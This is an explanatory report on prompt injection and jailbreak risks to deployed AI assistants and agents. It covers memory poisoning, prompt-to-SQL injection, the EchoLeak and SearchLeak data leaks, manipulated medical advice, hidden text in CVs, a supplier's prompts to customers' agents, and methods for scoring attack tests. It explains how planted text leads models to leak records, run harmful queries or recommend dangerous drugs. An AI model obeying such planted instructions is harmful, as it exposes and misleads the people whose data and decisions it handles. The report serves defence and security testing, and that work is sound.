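The origin of a text is especially easy to lose when an assistant saves notes for later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct prompts, in links that appeared in email traffic, that 31 ordinary companies had used to try to plant favourable entries about themselves in assistants' memories. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page.

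Clicking such a button opened the user's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. The planted text therefore arrived in the user's message, where a model is supposed to follow instructions. Training a model to distrust web pages and documents does not address this, because the software presents text from the company's link as if the user had written it.

Microsoft counted attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. The researchers could not reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. Several prompts combined an instruction to remember with marketing claims, so a poisoned memory can contain false content as well as commands. Microsoft also points out that an assistant that remembers a site as trustworthy may also trust comments that strangers post there.

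Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. That is reasonable for someone checking their own preferences, but it would not work for an office with notes on thousands of claimants, because no member of staff would recognise a false one. The office should record each note's source so that it can delete every note made from a fraudulent letter. It should also keep each claimant's notes separate and have them expire.

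### Queries the user has no right to run

A model that writes database queries can do damage more directly. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) use the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for attacks in which text in the prompt leads the model to write a harmful query. They built a job-listing site with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to data. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

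With the toolkit's standard prompt, the chatbot ran whatever query a user asked for, including one that deleted a table. The researchers then added written rules against changing data and against reading other users' information. Their attacks on each rule still succeeded in all 30 repetitions. Attacks also worked when the harmful text was in a database record that the chatbot read while helping an innocent user. Of the seven models they examined, GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate, but it also broke the rules.

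The system failed to enforce the boundary between what the user was entitled to do and what the chatbot's account could do. The only limits on the account were sentences in the prompt, which the database engine never received, so it ran every query with the account's full rights.

Parameterised queries don't solve this by themselves, because the model, rather than a programmer, writes the structure of each command. The office can recover much of the protection by giving the assistant a few fixed lookups, such as one for the status of a claim, and letting the model supply only the claim number. The software must still check that the claim belongs to the logged-in user. The assistant can't answer unusual questions this way, but most people who contact a benefits office want to know about their own claim.

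Some products do need a model that writes its own queries. Pedro and colleagues tested four repairs for them on an online bookshop with about two million reviews:

| Repair | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Changing or deleting records | Reading other people's records | Negligible |
| Rewriting each query to cover only the user's rows | Reading other people's records | False or hostile text in rows the user may read | About 2 milliseconds |
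| Loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand | Reading other people's records, if the model no longer needs to query personal data | Changes to records, and cases where the data is too long for the prompt | Under 1 millisecond |
| A second model that inspects query results | Many instructions planted in records | Text that deceives the second model too | About 0.4 seconds |

Together, the repairs stopped every attack the team had developed, but the team did not report testing the combination against adaptive attacks. This gap matters most for the second model, because an attacker can try to manipulate it in the same way as the first. The read-only account's protection against changes doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so it should hold for newer models and attacks.

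The rewriting method is similarly strong if the software implements it correctly. For a user $u$, it replaces each sensitive table $T$ with

$$T_u = \{\, r \in T : \mathrm{owner}(r) = u \,\}.$$

If the model then writes a query for every address in the table, the engine returns only the user's own. The value of $u$ must come from the login system. If the model could supply it, an attacker would only need to persuade the model that he was someone else. PostgreSQL, the database engine used in the study, can also restrict which rows a user can access itself, so separate software doesn't have to rewrite every query correctly.

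Newer models still need these limits, even when nobody is attacking them. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, gave models ordinary questions along with a description of what the user's role permitted. They represent a role's permissions as a set $\Pi_r$ of allowed combinations of table, column and operation. A query $Y$ obeys the rules if

$$\mathrm{Perm}(Y) \subseteq \Pi_r,$$

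where $\mathrm{Perm}(Y)$ is the set of combinations the query uses. Across the three collections of databases, GPT-5 wrote a forbidden query in 2.6%, 10.5% and 17.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%. Several small open models exceeded 65% on the two harder collections. Violations became more common as questions required the model to combine more tables, and a model sometimes reasoned correctly about the rules and then wrote a forbidden query anyway.

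A database engine can check permissions exactly, and Fei and Yang argue that it should remain responsible for enforcing them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes a second model that checks each query against the user's permissions before the engine runs it. This could spare users some confusing errors, but if it were the only safeguard, access would again depend on a model's judgement. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, recommends read-only execution and validation of every query, with audit logs and human review where mistakes would be serious.

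Strict enforcement can also lead the model to give wrong answers. Some engines return an error when a query breaks the rules, while others silently omit or mask the forbidden data. A model that receives an empty result may tell a claimant that she has no claim on file when the engine has withheld it. The software should therefore tell the model when the engine has refused access.

Column permissions also can't prevent every disclosure. Fei and Yang give the example of someone who isn't allowed to see salaries but can calculate them from hourly wages and hours worked. Their test doesn't cover such inferences. At the benefits office, the type of payment a person receives could reveal a disability even if the enquirer can't see the medical notes. Limiting each enquirer to their own rows would prevent most of these disclosures.

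### Records that leave through the answer

Database permissions can't prevent a leak of records that the user is entitled to read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that allowed such a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had legitimate access to an employee's emails and files. An outsider who could not use Copilot could send the employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with private material and produce an answer that sent some of that material to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025.

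Two boundaries failed. First, a stranger's email entered the same prompt as the organisation's private documents and could direct what the model did with them. Second, the model's answer, which should only have been text for the employee to read, could also make software contact an outside server.

The second failure is easy to overlook because displaying an answer can be enough to send data out. If the answer includes a picture stored on another server, the software displaying it may request the picture automatically. The picture's web address can contain data, and whoever runs the server receives that address. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists pictures, clickable links and tool calls as ways for data to leave. The benefits office could therefore remove its assistant's email tool and still leak data through the reply on the enquirer's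 screen.

Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which an outsider learns something from whether the assistant uses a tool. If the outsider can distinguish $M$ actions, each action can reveal up to $\log_2 M$ bits. With only two possibilities, such as using the tool or not, each action reveals at most one bit. This is far too slow for stealing a case file but enough to disclose whether a particular person receives a disability payment.

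EchoLeak got past three defenses that Copilot already had: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of sites its interface could load content from. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The full repair took about five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

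*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but Microsoft knew of no case in which it was used against customers. Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a working product, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Its novelty seems to have been that the victim didn't need to click anything.

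Willison attributes these leaks to systems that combine private data, text from untrusted people, and a way to send data out. Later flaws fit this explanation well. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and browsers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In June 2026, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft has patched it.

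Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A classifier that flags suspicious emails is probabilistic. Software that never loads external images is deterministic, because it blocks them whatever the model has written. Microsoft uses deterministic blocks against known methods of leaking data, and lets organisations stop Copilot from accessing labelled files. It also requires the user's approval for some actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user must send it.

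A deterministic block guarantees protection only on the route it covers, which helps explain why similar leaks recur. For example, a list of approved sites protects data only if none of those sites will forward requests elsewhere. Human approval is also limited because a person can catch a leak only if the screen shows the full message and its real recipient.

Reddy and Gujral also propose keeping emails from outside senders separate from internal documents in the prompt. The assistant would then miss some relevant information, but the separation would restore the boundary that EchoLeak crossed. Provenance is more useful here than against false passages because the software only has to check whether an email came from outside, which mail systems usually record, and not whether its contents are true.

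### The failures at the benefits office

The consequences for the office depend on which boundary fails:

| Failure | What it could expose | What it could change | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passage in the guidance store | Nothing by itself | Nothing in the case database | The earnings limit or deadline given to everyone who asks |
| False note in the assistant's memory | Nothing by itself | The notes on one claimant, or on many if they share a memory | Later replies that draw on the note |
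| Query beyond the enquirer's rights | Other claimants' addresses, payments and medical details | Bank details or claim decisions, if the account can write | The official record, and any staff decision based on it |
| Leak through a reply or email | Any record the assistant can retrieve | Nothing in the case database | Nothing, unless the message also contains false information |

A single uploaded letter could cause more than one of these failures. An instruction hidden in it might lead the assistant to query a neighbour's file and email the neighbour's address to a stranger. Limiting the assistant to the enquirer's own rows would stop the query, and limiting who it can email would stop the message from reaching the stranger. The office should have both limits. With only the recipient limit, the assistant could still show the neighbour's address on screen, and with only the row limit, it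 could still email the enquirer's own medical details to the landlord who wrote the letter.

Falsified records could be the hardest damage to repair. If the assistant's account can write to the database, an attacker could use it to change a claimant's bank account number. The new number would look like any other entry, and staff may pay money into that account for months. A read-only account prevents the assistant from making such changes. If claimants need to update their details, the assistant can pass the request to a separate form that requires a login and keeps the old value, so staff can see what changed and reverse it.

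None of these limits would detect a forged payslip, because it needs no hidden instruction and the claimant is allowed to upload it. If the assistant reads the payslip and reports the income shown, it has worked as designed, but the figure is still false. The office already has a procedure for checking payslips with the employer by email. The assistant must take the employer's email address from the office's own records, because an address printed on the payslip may belong to the forger.

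## Judging the harm to people and institutions

The forged payslip at the benefits office put a false income on file although no safeguard had failed. A safeguard can also fail without harming anyone, for example when a model follows a planted instruction that only changes its tone. An assessor who knows that a safeguard failed therefore still has to find out who is affected, how many people that is, whether they would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

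Ranking harms by how many people they affect can give a different order from ranking them by whether they can be undone. Suppose the office's assistant emails a claimant's address to a stranger. Only one person is harmed, but if she moved there to escape a violent partner, the office can do nothing to make the address secret again. If the assistant instead gives people the wrong earnings limit, hundreds may run up debts to the office. They will find out when the office asks for the money back, and it can cancel the debts if it knows who received the wrong figure.

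Some attacks cause harm without altering or deleting any records. Goh and colleagues describe attackers who repeatedly ask a hospital's system for an excessively detailed report on the same scan, which could slow the service for other patients.

### How one record reaches many people

A jailbreak in a chat window usually produces one answer for one user, who wanted it. A false passage in a shared database can reach every user whose question retrieves it, and none of them asked for it. The number of people who act on the passage is roughly

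$$H = n\,q\,p\,a\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of enquiries per day, $q$ is the share that retrieve the passage, $p$ is the probability that the model repeats the false statement, $a$ is the share of people who act on it, and $t$ is the number of days before somebody corrects it. If the benefits office receives 400 enquiries a day, 5% of them retrieve the passage on earnings, the model repeats the false limit 90% of the time, and half the enquirers rely on it, then nine people a day are misled into acting. After 30 days that makes 270.

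The office has the most control over $t$. Comparing the guidance store with the official manual every day would cut the 270 to about nine. The office also needs a log of which passages went into which answers, because without one it could correct the passage but not write to the people who had relied on it.

A false entry in one claimant's file normally reaches only the claimant and the staff who handle the claim, so $q$ is tiny, but the harm to the claimant may be severe.

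A shared record also helps an attacker whose planted text rarely works. Someone attacking through a chat window has to keep trying, but when the text sits in a shared record, each user's question is another attempt that takes no further effort from the attacker.

Goh and colleagues point out that an instruction could enter a hospital's patient records through an imported clinical note or an outside document. They argue that the possible harm grows with the model's permissions. In their example, an assistant that prepares patients' discharge papers may draft a medication change, but a clinician must approve it before the medication list changes. That approval keeps a bad draft out of the records that other staff and software rely on.

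### Medical advice

Two studies measured how readily models give dangerous medical advice when someone tampers with their prompts. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, took 1,200 real discharge notes from a Boston hospital, had GPT-4 shorten them, and kept 200 for testing. For each patient, a model had to suggest a diagnosis and a drug, list the tests needed, and say whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine. The researchers then added a malicious instruction to the prompt, hidden from the assistant's user.

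| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | GPT-4, normal → attacked | GPT-4o, normal → attacked | Llama 3.3 70B, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine | 100.0% → 4.0% | 88.1% → 6.5% | 99.5% → 2.5% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% → 80.6% | 1.0% → 61.2% | 3.0% → 86.0% |
| An MRI scan | 24.9% → 88.6% | 29.9% → 93.5% | 36.0% → 95.5% |

The combination was ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin, which together can cause serious bleeding. The researchers also found manipulated answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

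Patients would have had trouble noticing the manipulation, because the bad advice came with plausible reasons. A doctor might not have noticed either, since the models disagreed widely even without an attack. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama 2 70B for only 8%, so a sudden drop in recommendations could look like the normal output of a different model. Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to distinguish manipulated answers from clean ones. Its accuracy was below 1%, which is strange because guessing between two options should be right about half the time. The result shows that GPT-4 was useless as a detector in this test, but it is poor evidence of how well a purpose-built detector would do.

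The attacker in this study controls the assistant's hidden instructions, as a dishonest supplier or someone who had broken into the supplier's system could. A model that follows such instructions is doing what its developer trained it to do. The figures therefore describe the damage such an attacker could cause, not how often a sentence planted in a patient's notes would have the same effect. The study also tested the attack on PMC-Llama 13B, a model specialised in medicine, which recommended the dangerous combination for only 11.4% of patients, apparently because it was poor at following instructions in general.

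*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of three small commercial models on 12 scenarios written for the study, in which a patient and a chatbot talk for six turns. Each model went through each scenario six times, and in three of those a program altered the patient's message at the third turn. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 altered conversations and in 4 of the 108 unaltered ones. In 75 of the altered conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked whether it was safe.

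Five doctors graded the scenarios by the seriousness of the consequences, whether they were reversible, and whether regulators advise against the treatment. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time at every grade. (The published results for the two gravest groups appear to be swapped, since the list of scenarios implies 45 altered conversations in the gravest group and the results give 36. It makes little difference, because the two rates are 91.7% and 93.3%.)

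These grades describe the harm if the patient takes the treatment, so an assessor has to consider separately what might prevent that. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, but a pregnant woman would normally need a prescription for it, so a doctor and a pharmacist would both have to miss the error. Red ginseng, by contrast, is sold in shops. The doctors graded its harm as moderate for most chronic conditions and high for patients with cancer or active bleeding. The models recommended it in all 45 altered conversations designed to promote it, and kept recommending it in 41 of them.

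In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, with five runs each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. Five runs are very few. A model with a 50% chance of recommending the drug would still do so in all five runs about 3% of the time. The attack also assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser rewrote her message before it reached the model. Code with that access could probably also rewrite the reply on her screen, in which case even a model that resisted every attack would not protect her.

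Neither study involved patients receiving advice, so both measure what models would recommend and not injuries.

### Hiring

When planted text in a CV works, it mostly harms other applicants, who did nothing wrong. They are unlikely to find out, because rejected applicants rarely learn how their rivals scored, and nobody is likely to reopen the decision once the job is filled.

Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), report on CVs submitted to the job site Indeed, where they work. In every prompt injection they identified, the applicant had hidden the instruction in very small white text. They also ran 1,200 offline experiments, combining ten planted texts with five OpenAI models, 12 ways of arranging the prompt and two output formats. Each model graded how well a CV met each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence)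 to 4. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the number of zeros across 50 job-applicant pairs by a statistically significant amount.

| Model | Successful attacks, all arrangements | With the best arrangement | With the worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
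| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

How an employer's software supplier arranges the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. The most effective arrangement labelled the CV as untrusted and surrounded it with warnings that it contained an attack. But Akdemir and Levy chose the best arrangement for each model using the same ten texts they used to score it, so it might work less well against a new text. They also did not measure how the warnings affected the overall quality of the grades, which matters to honest applicants.

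The 52.1% is the share of experiments in which the planted text measurably inflated the grades, not the share of cheating applicants who get ahead. The study did not follow anyone to an interview or a job offer, and it does not report how many CVs on the site contain such text. It shows that applicants try this and that it can distort a score, but not how many jobs have gone to the wrong person.

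Akdemir and Levy preferred to stop hidden instructions in a CV from working and leave the applicant in the running, though employers might be tempted to reject every such applicant. Some applicants may be desperate, and others may have used a CV-writing tool that added the text without their permission. Automatic rejection would harm the second group for something they didn't know about.

### A supplier's prompts to its customers' agents

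In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing provider, was sending instructions to AI agents that used its official command-line tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), after about an hour of normal use, requests to the company's database, billing and other services started to fail, and some returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

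The text contained requests for the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, and the location of the project's code. It also contained questions about the agent's model, current task, instructions and available tools. The agent needed none of this information to answer the developer's requests.

Alibaba Cloud responded on the Chinese platform Weibo that very frequent calls from an agent had triggered a security policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the agent's environment. It said this was meant to tell suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such countermeasures in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

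The explanation does not fit everything the developer saw, because he got the same text in reply to a single request, as long as it included the tool's exact identifying string. His earlier hour of heavy use might have affected his account, but that is a guess. His checks suggested that the text came from the company's own servers, but he ran them on only one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

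Nobody has shown that any agent handed over the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The known harm is therefore small. The developer noticed because he looked at the raw response, but the owner of an unattended agent might never have seen the request or the reply. A login name or a private code address can't be taken back once another company has it. The number of customers who received the text is unknown.

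The sender's identity matters most here for anyone protecting a system. The text came from a supplier the developer had chosen, over a secure connection, in reply to a request from his own agent. A rule to trust tool results from reputable companies would have accepted the text.

### Criminal tools and attempted thefts

*Notes from Underground*, published by the security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that hides instructions to AI agents in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar tool is the most worrying for offices, because an invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read it.

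An advertisement is weaker evidence than a working attack because it shows only that a seller expects buyers. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and considers it debatable whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It suspects that criminals have been slow to change their methods because deceiving people still works well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) notes that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation of these techniques.

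Attempts on the open web are better documented. Proofpoint cites a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade automated advertising reviewers to approve it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes pages that the security company Forcepoint found. One contained complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment, and another tried to steer agents to a donation link. These resemble the cryptocurrency pages that Mascellino reported.

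A web page with hidden payment instructions causes a loss only if an agent visits it, reads and follows the hidden text, and has permission to pay, and the payment goes through without the owner cancelling it. Finding the page shows only that someone planted the instructions. To confirm a loss, an investigator would need a record of the payment, a log linking it to the hidden text, and evidence that the owner did not want the payment. Proofpoint and Forcepoint reported tools and attempts but identified no victim who lost money.

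### How much harm has occurred

Sceptics can point out that researchers have demonstrated far more than attackers are known to have achieved. EchoLeak, for example, could have exposed private files, but Microsoft knew of no customer it had been used against. Measurements of the public web also support the sceptics.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for known prompt injection phrases, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 instructions. Site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions found in the archive, often to identify AI systems or keep them away from the site's content. The most common template was merely a request for random numbers.

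The instructions also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed pages containing them, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure, which helps a model identify where a piece of text came from.

Google reached a similar view in an April 2026 post on its own search of the same archive. It found mostly pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts at promotion and efforts to deter agents. A few pages made unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but remained small, and Google published no underlying counts.

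These findings are good evidence that crude attacks are common and mostly fail, but weaker evidence about skilled attacks. Both searches used well-known phrases, so they would miss planted text in ordinary wording, like the fake pop-ups that defeated most defences in November 2026. Google's search also left out most social media. Khodayari and colleagues tested compliance on summaries, where a model has few ways to do damage. An average over the whole web is also a poor guide to the risk at the benefits office, because attackers would send letters straight to it.

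The lack of reported losses is stronger evidence when victims would notice the harm. People tend to notice missing money, so if agents were regularly emptying accounts, complaints would probably follow. But someone who lost out on a job to a candidate with a doctored CV has no reason to complain, and neither does a claimant whose diagnosis was leaked in an email she never saw. An organisation can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that such harms aren't happening, so it has to check its own logs.

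### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

Sceptics also argue that a jailbreak may produce an answer of little use. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues found that common scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgement, and that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable.

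Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate, but this loss is hard to measure directly because checking whether dangerous instructions work would itself be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. The jailbreaks overcame the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss varied greatly between jailbreaks, so a successful bypass could leave the model almost useless or nearly as good as before.

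Both papers tested models that developers have since replaced, so the papers' figures should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026. A more capable model may have less trouble answering well while decoding a disguised request or staying in character. An assessor who wants to rely on poor answers as a protection would have to measure answer quality on the model in use, and again after each update.

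The argument also applies only where the attacker needs a correct answer. A would-be poisoner, for example, may be hindered by bad chemistry. In the medical studies, bad advice was the attacker's aim, and a less capable answer could hurt the patient just as much. Answer quality also matters little when the model takes actions. If the benefits office's assistant emails a claimant's address to her former partner, he learns where she lives even if the rest of the email is full of mistakes.

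## Testing how well a system holds

An assessor who wants to know how a particular assistant would behave under attack has to test that assistant, because published results describe other systems and other attackers. Most tests produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal under a stated scoring rule. If the rule gives attempt $i$ a score $s_i$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rate over $n$ attempts is

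$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

An attack success rate is easy to calculate, but it depends on who attacked, how often they tried, what they asked for and who scored the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds mismatched comparisons of these rates in well-known jailbreak studies. It likens them to preferring a new drug because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

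### Writing the plan first

The benefits office could fit its plan on one page:

| Decision | What the office writes down |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A claimant or letter writer who knows how the assistant works but sees only its replies |
| Budget | 300 attempts at each goal, by two experienced testers who may revise their attempts after every reply |
| Success | Any part of another claimant's record appears in a reply or an outgoing email |
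| Harmless requests | 300 ordinary enquiries, including some that resemble attacks |
| System | A full copy of the assistant, with its filters and tools, connected to invented records |
| Repetition | After any change to the model, system prompt, tools, permissions or filters |

Testers first establish what access the attacker has, because it limits what they may do. *The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes attackers who can inspect everything inside a model, those who can see the probabilities behind its output, and those who see only the finished text. A member of the public who writes to the office sees only the text. But if the assistant runs on an open model, that person can download the same model, practise on it and send the office only what worked. The testers should then have a copy too. They should also know how the defences work, since computer security normally assumes that an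 attacker will find out.

For an assistant with tools, success has to be judged by what the assistant did, because its final answer can be misleading. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open models on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, in 29.5% of cases the model took an action before refusing, so scoring only the final message would have counted these cases as refusals.

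Harmless requests belong in the test because a system that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The most informative ones look a little like attacks, such as a desperate message from someone facing eviction, an enquiry in Ukrainian, or a doctor's letter that asks the office to phone the surgery. The office can't judge a new filter by the attack success rate alone. It may well reject one that stops nine more attacks in a hundred but also turns away nine more honest claimants in a hundred.

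Testing the whole system can give a very different result from testing the model. Suppose a planted instruction causes the model to try to send a record to a stranger, but the email tool blocks the message because it accepts only addresses already on file. The testers should record that the model followed the instruction and that the email tool prevented the leak. The office then knows that it relied on a single protection, and that records could leak if somebody relaxed it. The testers should use invented records, so that a successful attack doesn't disclose a real claimant's file.

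A ready-made test set saves work but may miss the attacks that matter most. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into 24 combinations of four targets and six techniques, then checked which ones the three main public test sets, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover. Together they covered at most six. InjecAgent and AgentDojo covered the same two, both involving instructions planted in outside data, while HarmBench covered only combinations in which the attacker wants harmful content. A good HarmBench score is therefore no evidence that the benefits assistant would protect its database. None of the six test sets in the wider audit covered attacks that slow or disrupt a service, although published attacks of this kind have multiplied the number of tokens 46-fold.

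Testers can use different procedures under the same test name. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of AI tests, lists results from a version that gives the model each harmful request directly and grades the answer with its own classifier. The original version applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. A supplier could quote a result from either version as its HarmBench score.

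After a change, the office should rerun the old attacks to check that none has started to work again. It also needs new attacks, because a repair may have blocked only the wording that testers reported. Keeping some test items private helps too. If a developer has trained a model on the items, the model may score well only because it has seen them.

An outside assessor can either check a developer's own test or run a new one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the first a confirmatory assessment, which may include repeating the developer's test, and the second a robustness assessment, in which outsiders usually choose their own methods. Repeating a test can expose a mistake or a misleading summary. If the developer used only old attacks, however, repeating the test won't show how the system handles newer ones, so a buyer who can afford only one assessment should usually pay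 for a new test.

### Deciding what counts as a success

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, February 2026) reports very different results for the same answers under two scoring rules. The researchers ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used a language model to sort the answers into four levels by how much harmful information they contained. Under a yes-or-no score, 22.6% of the attacks succeeded, but the result rose to 52.7% when partial leaks received partial credit.

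The weighted figure does not mean that more than half of the attacks worked. It is an average severity, in which one complete answer can count as much as several partial ones. But it does reveal something about the 77.4% of answers that the yes-or-no score treated as safe. If a complete answer has a weight of 1, those answers must have had an average weight of at least

$$\frac{0.527 - 0.226}{0.774} \approx 0.39,$$

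so a good many of them gave something away. The exact figure depends on the weights the researchers chose, and different weights would have changed it without any change in the models' behaviour.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju used the scores to look for weak points in the safeguards. They designed 13 techniques, each meant to get past one of four checkpoints. The checkpoints differ in whether a safeguard examines the request or the answer, and whether it reacts to wording or to intent. Techniques aimed at the wording of the request had a weighted score of 13%, compared with 72% to 79% for those aimed at the answer. The team could observe the models only from outside, so the four checkpoints are a hypothesis about how the safeguards work. The ranking is still useful to testers, who might otherwise focus mostly on suspicious words that current models already handle well.

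Partial credit makes sense where part of an answer can do harm. The benefits assistant might decline to give a neighbour's address but mention that the office sends her disability payments there. Under a rule based only on whether the address appeared, this would count as a complete defence. The office's plan avoids this by counting disclosure of any part of another claimant's record as a successful attack.

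Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter rule in *JailMeter*, where a jailbreak counts as successful only if the model understood the request and answered it completely and clearly. They object to the variety of rules in use and give seven jailbreak studies as examples. Some of these looked for stock refusal phrases, others for harmful content or a breach of a company's policy. On 330 hand-labelled answers that contained no obvious refusal, their scoring tool agreed with the labels 97.27% of the time. Because the labels follow the strict definition, this accuracy doesn't show whether the definition suits a particular risk. The definition suits a request for working instructions much better than a leak of personal data.

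Whatever the rule, a person or a program has to apply it, and both make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these mistakes enter the result. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that the judge wrongly calls successes. On average, the measured rate is then

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, half the attacks on each of two systems actually succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. In practice, one research team found that its judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models.

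False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best models. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 2% of the failures, the measured rate is about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false. A person should therefore read every reported success, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the reported failures. The office can use that check to estimate $t$ and $f$ for its own system, then calculate $\alpha$ from the measured rate.

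A test can also make a model look less safe than it is if some of its requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak evaluation by Chu and others. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten political requests, the researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, be borderline in seven, and be acceptable in two.

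### When the attacker keeps trying

A low success rate for one attempt can hide a high one for a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of giving in to a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. With $p = 0.014$, the formula gives an attacker about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 50% in 49 and 76% in 100.

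Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose the 1.4% is an average over ten requests, and the model always refuses nine of them and answers the tenth 14% of the time. An attacker who tries each request 100 times will almost certainly get an answer to the tenth and never to the others, so 10% of the requests eventually succeed, not the 76% given by the formula. Applied to the average, the formula overestimates this share whenever the chance of success varies between requests.

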